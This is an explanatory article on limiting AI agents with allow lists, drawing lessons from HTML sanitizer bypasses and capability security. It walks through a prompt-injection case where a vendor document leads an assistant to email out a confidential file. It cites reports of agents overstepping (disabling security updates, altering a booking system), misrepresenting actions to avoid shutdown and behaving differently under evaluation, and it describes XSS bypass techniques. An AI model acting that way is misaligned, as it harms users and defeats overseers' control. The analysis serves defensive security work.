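# Restricting AI agents to listed actions: what HTML sanitizer failures and capability security show

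## What does it mean to restrict an AI agent to listed actions?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions it proposes. The model only produces text, and the software acts on some of that text by opening files, sending messages, running commands or paying bills. Many people who deploy agents restrict them with an allow list, which names the actions the agent may take. The software refuses any other action or refers it to a person. A deny list instead names the actions the agent may not take and permits the rest.

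Two older areas of computer security can help us judge whether such a list can keep an agent within bounds. For about twenty years, web developers have used programs with allow lists to clean untrusted HTML, the markup language of web pages, and attackers have kept getting past those programs. Researchers in capability security have long argued that a program's rights should come from the references it holds to files and services rather than from a separate list. Judging either comparison requires knowing what happens between a user's request and its effect.

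### From request to effect

An office assistant, for example, might be able to read its user's mail and files and send messages. The user asks it to summarise a document from an outside vendor and e-mail back the summary. The model receives this request along with descriptions of the functions it may use, which developers call tools. It replies with a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given arguments. In this case, it requests the file-reading function with the path of the vendor's document. The call reaches the gate, the code that allows a proposed action, refuses it or refers it to a person. File reading is on the list, so the gate allows the call. The software reads the file and adds its text to the model's input, and the model proposes the next step.

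*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this request that goes wrong. The vendor's document contains a sentence telling its reader to send internal data to an outside address. The agent next reads a confidential file, then tries to e-mail an external recipient. Each call uses a tool that the assistant needs for its ordinary work. When the e-mail call reaches the gate, the model has written a function name, a recipient and a message, but nothing has left the company, so software can still stop the leak. Palumbo and colleagues point out that the tool's name doesn't help identify the leak, because the same function can send a harmless e-mail built from a public document or the contents of the confidential file.

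The gate has to be outside the model. Anthropic explains in its documentation for the coding agent Claude Code that the program enforces permission rules, while instructions in a prompt affect only what the model tries to do. So a prompt telling the office assistant never to write to strangers is only advice to the model and isn't part of the list.

### What a list can name

The simplest list contains only tool names. The office assistant gets functions for reading mail, reading files and sending mail, but none for deleting anything. In Claude Code, a deny rule consisting of just a tool's name removes that tool's description from the model's input. *Permissions*, the Docker Agent manual page on rules, also describes wildcards, which let one entry cover every tool whose name begins with "read_".

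A finer list also constrains arguments, either by type or by pattern. A calendar function that accepts only a date and a number of minutes cannot carry a message to anyone. A Docker rule may allow the shell, the program that runs typed commands, only when the command begins with `ls`, which lists files. OpenAI's *Rules*, written for the coding agent Codex, describes a stricter comparison, in which each of a command's first words must match the word, or one of several words, that the rule gives for that position. A rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change, does not match the same command with an option placed before `view`.

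A pattern does not check the parts of a call it leaves out. Anthropic lets deny and ask rules match a single parameter of a tool, but not allow rules, because one acceptable value would not show that the whole call is safe.

Lists can also name destinations, such as network hosts, file paths and message recipients. These are arguments too, but the author of the rule has to decide what counts as the same place. In Claude Code, a rule for `example.com` covers that host and none of its subdomains. A wildcard at the end of a domain name matches only as far as the next dot, which keeps the rule from covering a domain that an attacker could register. File paths raise a similar problem because a path may be a symbolic link, a file that points to another. Claude Code applies an allow rule only if both the requested path and the real file match, and a deny rule if either does.

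For the office assistant, the useful destinations to list are e-mail recipients. If the list contains only the addresses of the user and their colleagues, the gate blocks the e-mail in the vendor case, whatever the model read beforehand. But this rule also prevents the assistant from answering customers.

### Allow, deny and ask

Coding agents rarely rely on an allow list alone. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for agents that run shell commands. A deny list holds commands that must never run, an allow list holds commands that run without approval, and an ask list holds everything else. Commands on the ask list go to the user or, in some newer designs, to a second language model that decides whether to allow them. The ask list provides less protection than it appears to, because users approve 93% of the requests they receive.

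One command can match several rules, so the result depends on how the program settles the clash. Anthropic and OpenAI resolve it in favour of caution. OpenCode's *Permissions*, for an open-source coding agent, gives precedence to whichever matching rule comes last, and Docker puts allow rules ahead of ask rules. Suppose a programmer allows all commands of the version-control program git, and adds an ask rule for `git push`, which sends work to a shared server:

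| Agent | Which rule decides | What happens to `git push` |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code | Deny, then ask, then allow; the first match decides | The programmer gets a prompt |
| OpenAI's Codex | The most restrictive match | The programmer gets a prompt |
| Docker Agent | Deny, then allow, then ask | It runs without a prompt |
| OpenCode | The last match | It depends on which rule the programmer wrote second |

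In the first three agents, a deny rule overrides any allow rule, however specific. For example, someone who denies Claude Code all commands for Amazon's cloud cannot then allow it to list the files stored there. In OpenCode, a later allow rule can override an earlier deny rule. This is convenient for forbidding everything and then permitting one action, but dangerous if the author forgets the order of the rules.

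How a system handles actions that match no rule matters more than any of this. OpenCode asks the user, but its default policy starts with a rule that allows every action on every resource, then adds a prompt for reading certain files that often hold passwords. By default, it therefore behaves much more like a deny list with very few entries. In Docker, the handling depends on a mode setting. In "restricted" mode, calls run if an allow rule covers them or the software labels them safe, and Docker refuses the rest without asking. In "autonomous" mode, every call runs unless a deny rule or one of a few remaining checks intervenes. The same rules file can therefore work as an allow list or a deny list, depending on the mode. Docker says that even restricted mode is not a security boundary, and directs users who need isolation to a sandbox, where the operating system or a virtual machine limits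 what a process can access.

### Containment, and why an agent might propose harm

Containment means keeping every effect of the agent within stated bounds, whatever the model proposes. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 survey, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, used "confinement" for letting a borrowed program work with data while preventing it from releasing them. Containment is broader than confinement because it covers damage as well as leaks.

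Let *B* be the set of effects that the system's owner accepts. Containment requires that, for every sequence of proposals the model could make, the combined effects of the proposals the gate allows stay inside *B*. A month of good behaviour is evidence about the proposals the model made that month, but little evidence about the others it could make. Saltzer and Schroeder called this sort of aim a negative requirement, and thought it hard to prove because one has to show that one has anticipated every possible threat.

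Harmful proposals can come about in three ways, and a person who relies on a list is betting on something different each time.

**Injected text.** Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that steers it towards someone else's goal, like the sentence in the vendor's document. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction to approve the application in a CV that a language model will screen. David C explains that a database can keep commands and data apart, but a language model receives both as one run of text and predicts what comes next, so the flaw may never have a complete fix. David C calls such a model "inherently confusable", after the confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that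 authority. David C therefore advises constraining the system's actions with ordinary, deterministic code and assessing the worst case as if the attacker had direct access to the tools.

A gate with a list is code of that kind. Anyone who relies on it to stop injection assumes that no listed call would help the attacker, whichever allowed arguments it is given. The attacker may well have read the list. Chen and Lin assume this because programmers often store a project's rules in the same repository as its source code.

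In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a warning after a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes. The assistant made an error, with no attacker involved: it changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not undo it.

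A list of permitted actions prevents mistakes only when they differ visibly from correct work. They often do, and even a rough list will stop an assistant from using a tool it shouldn't; Docker recommends permissions for preventing accidents of this sort. But the list can't distinguish deleting the wrong file in a permitted folder from deleting the right one. An agent can also go wrong by pursuing its goal in ways its operators didn't intend. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six security agencies from five countries, describes agents that find loopholes while pursuing an assigned goal, such as one that switches off security updates because its operators told it to maximise uptime. Such an agent may look for a way round a refusal even though nobody meant it to.

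The agent may have **a goal of its own**. The six agencies treat deception as a separate risk, and mention systems that misrepresent their actions to avoid shutdown, conceal vulnerabilities they have found, or behave differently under evaluation. Safety depends most on the list in this case, because the agent can study it, wait, and spread the harm over many ordinary-looking calls. Good behaviour in testing is also weaker evidence than usual. The agent must have no permitted way to change the list. Palumbo and colleagues state that their own system's guarantee does not cover rules that authorise changes to the rules or to the monitoring software.

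In all three cases the gate may receive the same tool call, so Palumbo and colleagues assume nothing about why an agent proposes an action and treat the agent as a component that may attempt anything. The cause still matters to the person writing the list, because it determines how hard something will search for gaps in the list.

### The case for listing what is permitted

The preference for allow lists predates language models by decades. Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms, three of which apply directly to the gate.

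Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, which they credited to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". They argued that the designer of any large system will think too little about some objects. If the system requires explicit permission, such a mistake tends to block legitimate access, and a user who cannot work soon complains. If it only excludes what is listed, the mistake tends to allow access that should have been refused, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Suppose a supplier adds a function to the office assistant for sharing folders by public link. An allow list blocks the function until somebody adds it, whereas a deny list leaves it available from the first day, and the company may not find out until something leaks.

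Chen and Lin make the same point about shell commands, arguing that a deny list blocks only what its authors thought to write down, and that many other commands can usually achieve the same result. This is the standard argument for allow lists, and a good one, but it concerns only omissions. An allow-list entry that covers more than its author realised also lets unintended actions through, and just as quietly, as "May send mail" did in the vendor case.

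Least privilege, the second of the principles, means that every program and every user should work with only the rights the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. The six agencies give two everyday examples of breaches: a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings but needs only those of the user who asked, and an e-mail assistant with write access to any inbox.

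Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder extended it to start-up, recovery and shutdown, and were suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. The agencies give the example of an agent that handles customer-support tickets. An attacker takes over a scheduling component from another supplier, and the agent keeps calling account functions with authorisations it obtained at start-up, although each call should have required a fresh check. The principle also implies that every route to an effect must go through the check. Anthropic warns that restricting Claude Code's web-fetching tool to certain domains does not keep the agent off the rest of the network if the agent may also run shell commands that fetch pages.

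### Approving a description

Even a gate that checks every call checks only text. An HTML sanitizer also checks only text, in its case untrusted HTML. The office assistant's user may depend on one every day, because webmail services use sanitizers to stop a stranger's message from carrying a script that would run in the reader's browser with access to the mailbox. The sanitizer works out the structure of the message, removes every element and attribute that is not on its list of permitted ones, and writes out the rest. The browser then works out the structure of that output itself and displays the result.

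A gate for shell commands has much the same design as an HTML sanitizer. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) defines such a gate as a parser with a set of rules. The gate computes *rules*(*parse*(*s*)) for a command string *s*. If the result is "allow", it passes *s* itself to the shell, which interprets the string again. Both the sanitizer and the gate approve input that another program then acts on. Harm can occur if the two programs interpret the input differently, or if they interpret it the same way but the rules allow something dangerous.

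## Why did HTML sanitizers keep failing?

Cross-site scripting, or XSS, is an attack that makes a stranger's code run as part of somebody else's web page. Browsers normally prevent a script from one site from reading what another site shows its users. But a browser gives a script inside a page the rights of that page's site, even if the script arrived in a comment or an e-mail. The script can then read the page, copy the cookies that keep a user logged in, and act in the user's name. A website that needs only plain text from strangers can prevent this by encoding the text, replacing characters such as angle brackets with codes that the browser displays as those characters but does not treat as markup. Webmail services and blogs need to keep bold type, links and pictures, so they use a sanitizer instead.

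### From text to tree and back

To apply its list, a sanitizer first parses the stranger's text into a tree of elements, in which a table contains rows and a row contains cells. Securitum, a security company, gives an example list that allows four elements (blocks, bold, italics and images) and one attribute, the image's address. If a message contains an underlined word and an image with a script attached, a sanitizer using this list removes the underlining and the script and keeps the rest. It then writes the remaining tree out as text, a step called serialization, and the browser parses that text again.

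Let *x* be the stranger's text, `P_s` the sanitizer's parser, `F` the filter that applies the list, `S` the serialization step and `P_b` the browser's parser. The user gets

`P_b(S(F(P_s(x))))`

The sanitizer has checked only the tree `T = F(P_s(x))`. This check is enough only if `P_b(S(T))` is the same tree as `T`, or an equally harmless one. Frederik Braun, who worked on the browser's built-in sanitizer, points out that most other sanitizers involve two parses like this.

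A price list with a heading in the wrong place shows how the trees can differ:

`<table><h2>Prices</h2><tr><td>Tea</td></tr></table>`

HTML does not allow a heading directly inside a table. If a page has one there, browsers move it above the table, a repair called foster parenting. A sanitizer with a simpler parser might leave the heading where its author wrote it. If all the elements are on the allowed list, the filter deletes nothing and the serialization step produces the same HTML again. The browser then builds a tree with the heading above the table, which differs from the tree the sanitizer approved.

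A misplaced heading is a harmless example of a parser differential, where two programs read the same text as different structures. Attackers look for differentials in which something the sanitizer treats as harmless text becomes an element that runs a script.

Giving the sanitizer the browser's own parser would solve the problem with the heading, because the first parse would move it above the table and the second would leave it there. Other trees would still change when serialized and parsed again. *Parsing HTML documents*, a chapter of the HTML standard, which WHATWG maintains, warns that parsing the serialized text may not return the original tree and that this can enable cross-site scripting. One of its examples is a link that contains a table with another link directly inside the table. HTML doesn't allow a link inside a link, but foster parenting moves the inner link out of the table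 and leaves it inside the outer link. When the browser parses the serialized version of this tree, the second link's opening tag closes the first link, and the two links and the table end up side by side. The two trees differ even though `P_s` and `P_b` are the same parser.

Browsers could avoid much of this by refusing broken markup. *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time* (Klein and Johns, 2024) explains that they don't because so many websites break the rules that a browser with a strict parser couldn't display a large part of the web.

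A sanitizer has one advantage over the shell-command gate Li describes, because it writes new text instead of passing on the original string. It could in principle write only text that every browser parses the same way, but for most of the past twenty years sanitizers have not done so.

### MySpace and the webmail filters

In October 2005 a worm spread through the social network MySpace. Samy Kamkar, who wrote it, later described the site's filter in *Technical explanation of The MySpace Worm*. The filter seemed to permit only links, images, blocks and perhaps a few other elements. It removed script elements and the attributes that run a script when something happens on the page. But it let users style their profiles, and some browsers of the time, including Internet Explorer and some versions of Safari, ran scripts in style rules. According to a mailing-list message by rSYN (2005), the worm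 made Kamkar the "hero" of anyone who viewed an infected profile and copied itself into that viewer's profile, where it infected the next visitor.

MySpace had allowed content it considered decorative, but some browsers could run that content as a program. This hole could exist even when MySpace's filter and the browser agreed about the structure of the page.

A subtler problem came to light after a user reported a bug in a browser's print preview in 2006. In 2007 a researcher named Hasegawa worked out that the browser was changing the quotation marks around attribute values when it copied the page, so text that had been safely inside an attribute could end up outside it. Heiderich, Schwenk and colleagues showed in *mXSS Attacks* (2013) that this bug belonged to a wider class, which they named mutation XSS. In these attacks, the text contains no working script when it passes the filter, but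 the browser creates one when it rewrites the text.

The rewriting usually involved `innerHTML`, a property that lets a page's code read part of the page as text or replace it with new text. Reading it serializes the tree, and writing to it parses the text again. To save work, browsers tidied the text in the process. In a harmless example, Internet Explorer 8 dropped an empty attribute and put the tag names in capitals. In harmful ones, browsers decoded characters that had been encoded for safety, so a value inside a style rule could be parsed as markup. Heiderich and colleagues described seven variants, which together affected all three major browser families. Only Hasegawa's was already known.

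Webmail services were the most affected. Heiderich and colleagues found holes in almost every one they examined, including Microsoft Hotmail, Yahoo! Mail, Rediff Mail, Open-Xchange and Roundcube. Opening a malicious message often did not start the attack, because most of these programs did not use `innerHTML` to display it. Clicking "Reply" could start it, because the program then copied the message into an editor. All the sanitizers they tested were also vulnerable, including HTML Purifier, htmLawed, kses, AntiSamy and jsoup. The number of other vulnerable websites is harder to estimate. About a third of the 10,000 most popular sites used the risky code patterns, but a site is vulnerable only if a stranger's text passes through them.

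To stop all of this without deleting harmless content, a filter on a server would have had to simulate how three browser families rewrite HTML. The sanitizers' developers instead added rules for the mutations they knew about. Heiderich and colleagues mostly tried to get the browser makers to correct the rewriting, and several of their reports led to changes. They also concluded that well-formed HTML can be ambiguous, because only part of it survived being read out and written back, and which part depended on the browser.

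### DOMPurify in 2019 and 2020

DOMPurify, a sanitizer maintained by the security company Cure53, normally runs inside the user's browser and uses the browser's own parser, which removes most of the differences between `P_s` and `P_b`. A tree can still change when the same parser reads it back, as in the problem of the two links. *Pentest-Report DOMPurify 02.2015* (filedescriptor, 2015), an early audit, rated one mutation bypass as critical. That bypass involved namespaces, as did the best-known bypasses of the following years.

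An element's namespace determines which language it belongs to. Besides HTML, web pages can contain drawings in SVG and formulas in MathML, which both use tags that look like HTML. The same tag can behave differently in each language. In HTML, a `style` element can contain only text, so a parser treats everything up to its closing tag as text, even if it looks like a tag. In SVG or MathML, a `style` element can contain other elements. If an element changes namespace between the two readings, text can therefore become markup, or the reverse. Unlike most sanitizers, DOMPurify permits all three languages by default.

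In 2019 Michał Bentkowski of Securitum found that Chrome and Safari repaired a certain kind of stray tag by putting an HTML paragraph directly inside an SVG drawing, which the HTML standard does not allow. DOMPurify found nothing forbidden in the resulting tree. But when the browser parsed the serialized text, it followed the standard and closed the drawing at the paragraph, so everything after that point became HTML instead of SVG. DOMPurify 2.0.1 fixed the problem, and Securitum published the details a day after its release. Users who could not update were advised to forbid SVG and MathML.

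This could still pass for a browser bug, but the next bypass used behaviour that the standard prescribes. Bentkowski published it in September 2020 and explains it in *Mutation XSS via namespace confusion*. It relied on nested forms, which HTML doesn't allow but badly nested tags can still produce. WHATWG gives this as another example of a tree that changes when it is written out as HTML and parsed again. The second time, the parser ignores the inner form's opening tag, and a field inside it becomes part of the outer form. In the bypass, losing the inner form gave an element a new parent and therefore a new namespace. Other researchers got the same result with tables, because foster parenting also gives elements new parents.

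The first patch searched the text in the tree for signs of hidden markup but didn't search the comments. PortSwigger's *Bypassing DOMPurify again with mutation XSS* describes using a comment to get past the patched version.

Bentkowski then wrote a more general repair, described in *Helping secure DOMPurify*. DOMPurify now has a separate list of elements for each of the three languages and a short set of rules for where one language may begin inside another. For example, HTML can change to SVG only at an `svg` element. DOMPurify deletes any element that breaks these rules. The old list allowed a paragraph anywhere, but the new rules allow it in HTML and not directly inside a drawing. Trees of the kind that changed on re-reading no longer pass the filter, so nobody has to predict what each of them would change into.

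### Sanitizers that websites write themselves

Many websites' developers write a few lines of their own code to delete or encode suspicious characters instead of using a library. Klein, Barber and colleagues, in *Hand Sanitizers in the Wild* (2022), measured how well this works on the 20,000 most popular websites. They modified the Firefox browser to track all text from a page's web address, which an attacker can choose by sending someone a link. Whenever this text reached a function that could run it as code, the browser recorded every change the page had made to it. The team used these records to build a mathematical model of each sanitizer, searched the model for inputs that would get past it, and tried those inputs on the live page.

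One study found 705 different sanitizers on 1,415 domains. Of these, 12.5%, or about 88, were insecure, and the researchers' program produced a working bypass for roughly half of the insecure ones. Popular sites had insecure sanitizers too. Some of the mistakes are simple. By default, JavaScript's function for replacing text changes only the first match, so a sanitizer can remove one dangerous character and leave the next. Another standard function encodes double quotation marks but not single ones, so it works only if the surrounding code uses double ones.

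One in eight of these hand-written sanitizers was insecure, even under a lenient test. Klein and colleagues checked only whether each sanitizer was good enough for the exact place where they found it. Most would have failed in a slightly different place, so an unrelated edit to the page could make it vulnerable even if nobody touched the sanitizer.

### Twelve million fragments

The obvious advice after such a result is to use a library with a real HTML parser. Klein and Johns tested that advice on 11 widely used sanitizers, written for five programming languages and meant mostly for servers. No general method can prove that two parsers agree on every input, so they searched for disagreements by trial. They picked 47 elements with awkward parsing rules from the HTML standard. Their program then generated 12 million different fragments by taking a simple piece of markup that runs a script,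 which any sanitizer should recognise, and wrapping it at random in up to 25 layers of difficult HTML.

The researchers ran each fragment through each sanitizer, once with the default settings and, where possible, once with a permissive list that allowed all the elements the program used. They loaded any output that still contained the script into Chromium, Firefox and WebKit, the engine behind Safari, and recorded whether the script ran. Without a sanitizer, the script ran in 855,290 of the fragments.

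The table also gives the similarity between each sanitizer's tree and Chrome's, calculated as the number of end points the two trees share divided by the number that occur in either. A score of 1 means the trees match.

| Sanitizer | Similarity to Chrome | Scripts run, default list | Scripts run, permissive list |
|---|---|---|---|
| rgrove/sanitize | 0.94 | 0 | 2,178 |
| HtmlSanitizer | 0.90 | 0 | 966 |
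| DOMPurify, older parser | 0.88 | 31 | 154 |
| DOMPurify, newer parser | 0.87 | 0 | 341 |
| AntiSamy | 0.58 | 7 | 2,116 |
| Typo3 html-sanitizer | 0.52 | 4,754 | 52,214 |
| jsoup | 0.51 | 0 | 13,265 |
| google-caja-sanitizer | 0.50 | 5,354 | no such setting |
| sanitize-html | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| sanitizer | 0.36 | 4,971 | no such setting |
| loofah | 0.22 | 0 | no such setting |
| HtmlRuleSanitizer | 0.15 | 5,080 | 34,384 |

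Klein and Johns bypassed nine of the 11 sanitizers, six of them with default settings. They reported 16 separate bypasses, not counting two abandoned projects. In 19,843 cases, a sanitizer turned a harmless HTML fragment into a dangerous one. This happened, for example, when a sanitizer decoded safely encoded text and wrote it out as live markup.

How closely a sanitizer's parser matched the browser's did not reliably predict its safety. With the permissive list, 2,178 scripts still ran in the output of rgrove/sanitize, whose parser came closest to Chrome's, while loofah let nothing through, though its parser agreed with Chrome's on only about a fifth of the end points. The difference was in serialization, where only loofah and sanitize-html consistently encoded whatever they had read as text. Even if the browser puts that text in a different place, the encoded characters cannot become an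 element. Klein and Johns estimate that encoding all text and attribute values would have prevented 14 of the 16 bypasses.

They nevertheless conclude that a sanitizer on a server cannot be both secure and accurate, where "accurate" means that it leaves harmless content intact. This is partly because the correct reading depends on facts the server doesn't have. The `noscript` element holds content for browsers that cannot run scripts. A browser reads that content as text if scripting is on and as markup if it is off, and four of the bypasses came from sanitizers that assumed the wrong one. Firefox also read some SVG content differently from the standard, so the same text could be harmless in Chrome and dangerous in Firefox. A sanitizer that follows the standard exactly would still be wrong for some users. A server-side sanitizer could still be secure if it were inaccurate, and sanitize-html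 was not bypassed in the test partly because it deleted a lot, including harmless text that other sanitizers would have kept.

*Parse Me Baby One More Time*, Klein's slides for a talk about the study, describes a similar flaw in HotCRP, which many academic conferences use to manage their reviews. Conferences on HotCRP's main site share login data, so a script planted in one conference's pages could have captured a password that also worked for the others, including several leading conferences in the researchers' own field, computer security.

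### Jodit in 2026

Jodit is a text editor that developers build into websites so that visitors can format what they write. On 1 July 2026, OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, recorded a mutation bypass in Jodit's sanitizer in *CVE-2026-58263* (2026). INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 7.2 out of 10, or "high", in its own *CVE-2026-58263* entry.

The attack used the same parts as in 2020: a MathML formula, a table, and a `style` element whose content changed from text to markup. Jodit's *Mutation XSS via MathML*, the maintainers' account, explains that the sanitizer checked only the elements in the tree. The dangerous part had been parsed as text, so the sanitizer skipped it. When the editor put the sanitized HTML back on the page, the browser parsed it again, and this time the dangerous part ended up outside the `style` element as active markup.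 A website that later displayed the saved HTML would run the script without the reader clicking anything.

Jodit's maintainers decided against running the sanitizer again on its own output, because each reading may uncover another layer and an attacker can hide the dangerous part one level deeper. Instead, before the ordinary check begins, version 4.12.28 removes HTML elements inside a formula or drawing, except at the few points where the standard allows them. Bentkowski made a similar repair to DOMPurify about six years earlier. That repair was public and well explained, but it protected only DOMPurify's users.

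### Wrong lists and wrong readings

These failures fall into two groups, depending on whether the tree `T` that the sanitizer approved is harmful. If displaying `T` would do harm, the list or the code that applies it is wrong. If `T` is harmless but the browser's tree is harmful, the list may be correct, and the sanitizer has applied it to a different tree from the one the browser built.

MySpace's filter had a wrong list, which allowed style rules that some browsers would run. One of the 16 bypasses in Klein and Johns's 2024 study was also a list error. AntiSamy did not safely handle elements that its configuration failed to mention, a mistake that Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults should prevent. In the DOMPurify bypasses of 2019 and 2020, the Jodit flaw of July 2026, and 14 of the 16 bypasses from 2024, the sanitizer misread the HTML. The remaining bypass came from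 the way a parser wrote its text out. The 2024 proportion is weak evidence about sanitizers in general, because Klein and Johns were looking for parser differentials and deliberately used scripts that every list should catch.

Some cases are mixed. NVD's *CVE-2026-0540*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a DOMPurify flaw in which a pattern omitted the names of five elements. This was a listing error, but it mattered only because a browser may read the content of those elements as text. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62324* (2026) describes a second Jodit flaw from that month. Jodit's rule against links that run scripts was sound, but the code checked the raw address against it, and browsers ignore certain spelling variations before they follow a link.

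A developer can fix a wrong list by correcting the entry, but when the sanitizer misreads the HTML, no single entry is at fault. Shortening the list still helps, because fewer permitted elements bring fewer awkward parsing rules into play. This is why Securitum's advice to forbid SVG and MathML worked as a stopgap. Klein and Johns also found that permitting more elements allows more bypasses. Their permissive list was extreme, but most of the bypasses that depended on it needed only one or two additional elements. A developer who checks that a new element is harmless in itself may still let in a script, because the element can change how the browser reads its neighbours.

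Even a correct reading can become wrong later, because `P_b` depends on where the text ends up. OSV's *GHSA-h8r8-wccr-v5f2* (2026), an advisory from March, describes text that DOMPurify had cleaned properly but that became dangerous when a website wrapped it in certain other elements before putting it on the page. The sanitizer had already run, so it could not account for the wrapping.

### How much do maintained sanitizers stop?

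Sanitizer maintainers could object that this history records failures but omits the attacks that sanitizers stopped. The 2024 figures support them. With the default list and the newer parser, DOMPurify let none of the 12 million fragments run a script, and five other sanitizers did equally well. Even in the worst default result, only 5,354 scripts ran, compared with 855,290 without a sanitizer. With the permissive list, DOMPurify let 341 through. Without a sanitizer, anyone who can copy a script from a textbook could attack a website, whereas finding these bypasses took specialists or millions of automated attempts.

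Repairs often come quickly too. Fixed versions of DOMPurify and Jodit were available when the researchers' accounts appeared, and by the time Klein and Johns published, the maintainers had fixed most of the flaws the pair had reported. Some reported flaws fall outside what a sanitizer promises to prevent. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-65911*, Cure53 regards one reported DOMPurify flaw as an edge case outside the threats it intends to cover, although the advisory lists a patched version.

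These results strongly support using a maintained sanitizer, but they are weaker evidence that its output is safe. The counts come from randomly generated fragments, whereas an attacker can download the same sanitizer, test it in private for as long as they like, and send the one fragment that works. For containment, 341 scripts out of 12 million fragments is therefore much the same as one. The default results are reassuring only for sites that keep the default list, and Klein and Johns assume that changing it is common. AntiSamy, for instance, comes with a configuration modelled on eBay's that permits even `noscript`.

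A fix also protects only the users who install it. The flaw behind DOMPurify's 31 default failures was in jsdom, a separate parser it needs when running on a server. jsdom's developers had fixed the flaw before Klein and Johns could report it, but updating DOMPurify did not update jsdom, and projects from Mozilla and Grafana Labs were still using the vulnerable combination. The two sanitizers based on Google's abandoned Caja project had nobody left to fix them. Klein and Johns searched for software that still used them and, by publication, had persuaded the developers of one Adobe project to switch.

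## What repaired the sanitizers, and what harm could permitted markup still do?

Mutation XSS depends on a second parse, so the people who write the HTML standard designed the Sanitizer API, which parses only once. The API is a set of functions in the browser, and the most important is `setHTML`. A page's code calls `setHTML` on an element, such as the box that will hold a comment, and supplies the stranger's text. The browser parses the text, filters it and puts the resulting tree in the box.

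### One parse, in the right place

Braun's *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()* describes an earlier plan for a function that would take text and return cleaned text, as DOMPurify does. The page would still have had to parse the returned text, and might have parsed it differently from the sanitizer, because HTML's parsing rules depend on the surrounding elements. Most sanitizers parse the text in a new document, whereas the page parses the result inside a particular element. The designers could have let developers tell the sanitizer which element to assume, but a developer could still have put the returned text somewhere else, so `setHTML` returns nothing.

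An older sanitizer parses `x`, filters it and turns it back into text, which the browser parses again, so the user gets `P_b(S(F(P_s(x))))`. With `setHTML`, the browser parses `x` in the context of the element that will contain it and filters the result, so the user gets `F(P_b(x))`. The filtered markup can't change in a second parse because the browser doesn't parse it again. This removes the cause of the DOMPurify bypasses of 2019 and 2020 and of the mutation flaw in Jodit. It also prevents the failure in which a website wrapped clean text in other elements, because there is no text to wrap. If Firefox and Chrome parse a drawing differently, each browser filters the result of its own parse.

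The filter `F` can still have a bad list, but the designers limited the damage it can do. MDN's *Element*, a reference page for developers, explains that `setHTML` always removes scripts, frames, embedded objects and the attributes that run a script on an event, even if the developer's list permits them. WHATWG's *Dynamic markup insertion*, another chapter of the HTML standard, says it would be a bug if any configuration let through markup that can run a script. The default list permits many MathML and SVG elements, although Securitum once advised some DOMPurify users to forbid both languages.

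All this protection ends if a developer reads the filtered tree back out as text and parses it again. WHATWG strongly discourages this and tells developers to treat any such text as untrusted. For example, a website that saves what its visitors write in an editor like Jodit would have to call `setHTML` in each reader's browser every time it shows the saved text, rather than just cleaning the text once before saving it.

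The API also does not sanitize HTML that a server writes directly into a page. Nizry, in *Sanitize Client-Side*, argues that servers are the wrong place to sanitize HTML. Most of the sanitizers Nizry examined that were written in PHP, a language for web servers, used PHP's built-in parser, which followed the outdated HTML 4 standard. They therefore misread comments and other features whose rules had changed in HTML5. PHP's maintainers added a warning to their documentation in October 2023. A newer parser would remove those errors, but not the differences between readers' browsers.

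### Stopping text that skips the sanitizer

`setHTML` protects only the places where developers use it. By default, `innerHTML` and several other old functions still parse text without filtering it, so one forgotten call on a large website can be enough for an attack.

A second browser feature, Trusted Types, deals with forgotten calls. Website Spec, a reference site for web developers, explains that it lets a website make the browser reject plain text at dangerous functions, such as `innerHTML` and `eval`, which runs text as code. These functions then accept only objects that other code cannot forge, created by a policy, which is code that the site's developers write to check or clean text. `setHTML` still accepts plain text because it always filters, so switching to it is often an easy and safe way to fix code that Trusted Types has blocked.

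Trusted Types comes close to Saltzer and Schroeder's complete mediation, at least for the functions it covers. It would also help with the hand-written sanitizers that Klein, Barber and colleagues found across the web, because a reviewer could read a site's few policies instead of searching its whole code for places where text becomes markup. But the browser does not check whether a policy is any good, and it accepts one that returns every text unchanged. A site can now also use its policy to attach a sanitizer to `innerHTML` and the other old functions, but WHATWG warns that if this new part of the policy is present and supplies no sanitizer, the browser skips the older part that cleaned the text and leaves the text unfiltered.

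All the major browsers now support Trusted Types. Chrome and Edge have had it since 2020 and Safari since version 26. Wang (2025) announced in *Intent to ship* that Firefox would turn it on by default in version 148.

`setHTML` took longer. Work on the Sanitizer API began in 2020, and Chrome shipped an early design in version 105. Jack J's *Sanitizer API deprecation* explains that Chrome later deprecated that design because the specification had changed so much. According to Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML*, Firefox 148 was the first browser with the standardized version, in February 2026. Chrome for Developers (2026) announced it for Chrome 146 in March, and Edge 146 has it too. In August 2026, web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API* still listed Safari as not supporting it, so a website with Safari visitors also needs a library such as DOMPurify.

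### Names that a page's scripts rely on

These repairs help ensure that the browser displays the tree the filter approved. An approved tree can still do harm if the rest of the page gives its contents a meaning the filter did not account for.

HTML lets authors name an element with an `id` or `name` attribute, for instance so that a link can jump to a heading. For historical reasons, browsers also let a page's scripts refer to some named elements as if they were variables. If a stranger's element has the same name as a variable or browser function that a script relies on, the script may get the element instead. This is called DOM clobbering, after the document object model (DOM), the tree that the browser builds from a page. In *DOM Clobbering*, Braun (2022) credits Gareth Heyes with first describing these techniques, in 2013.

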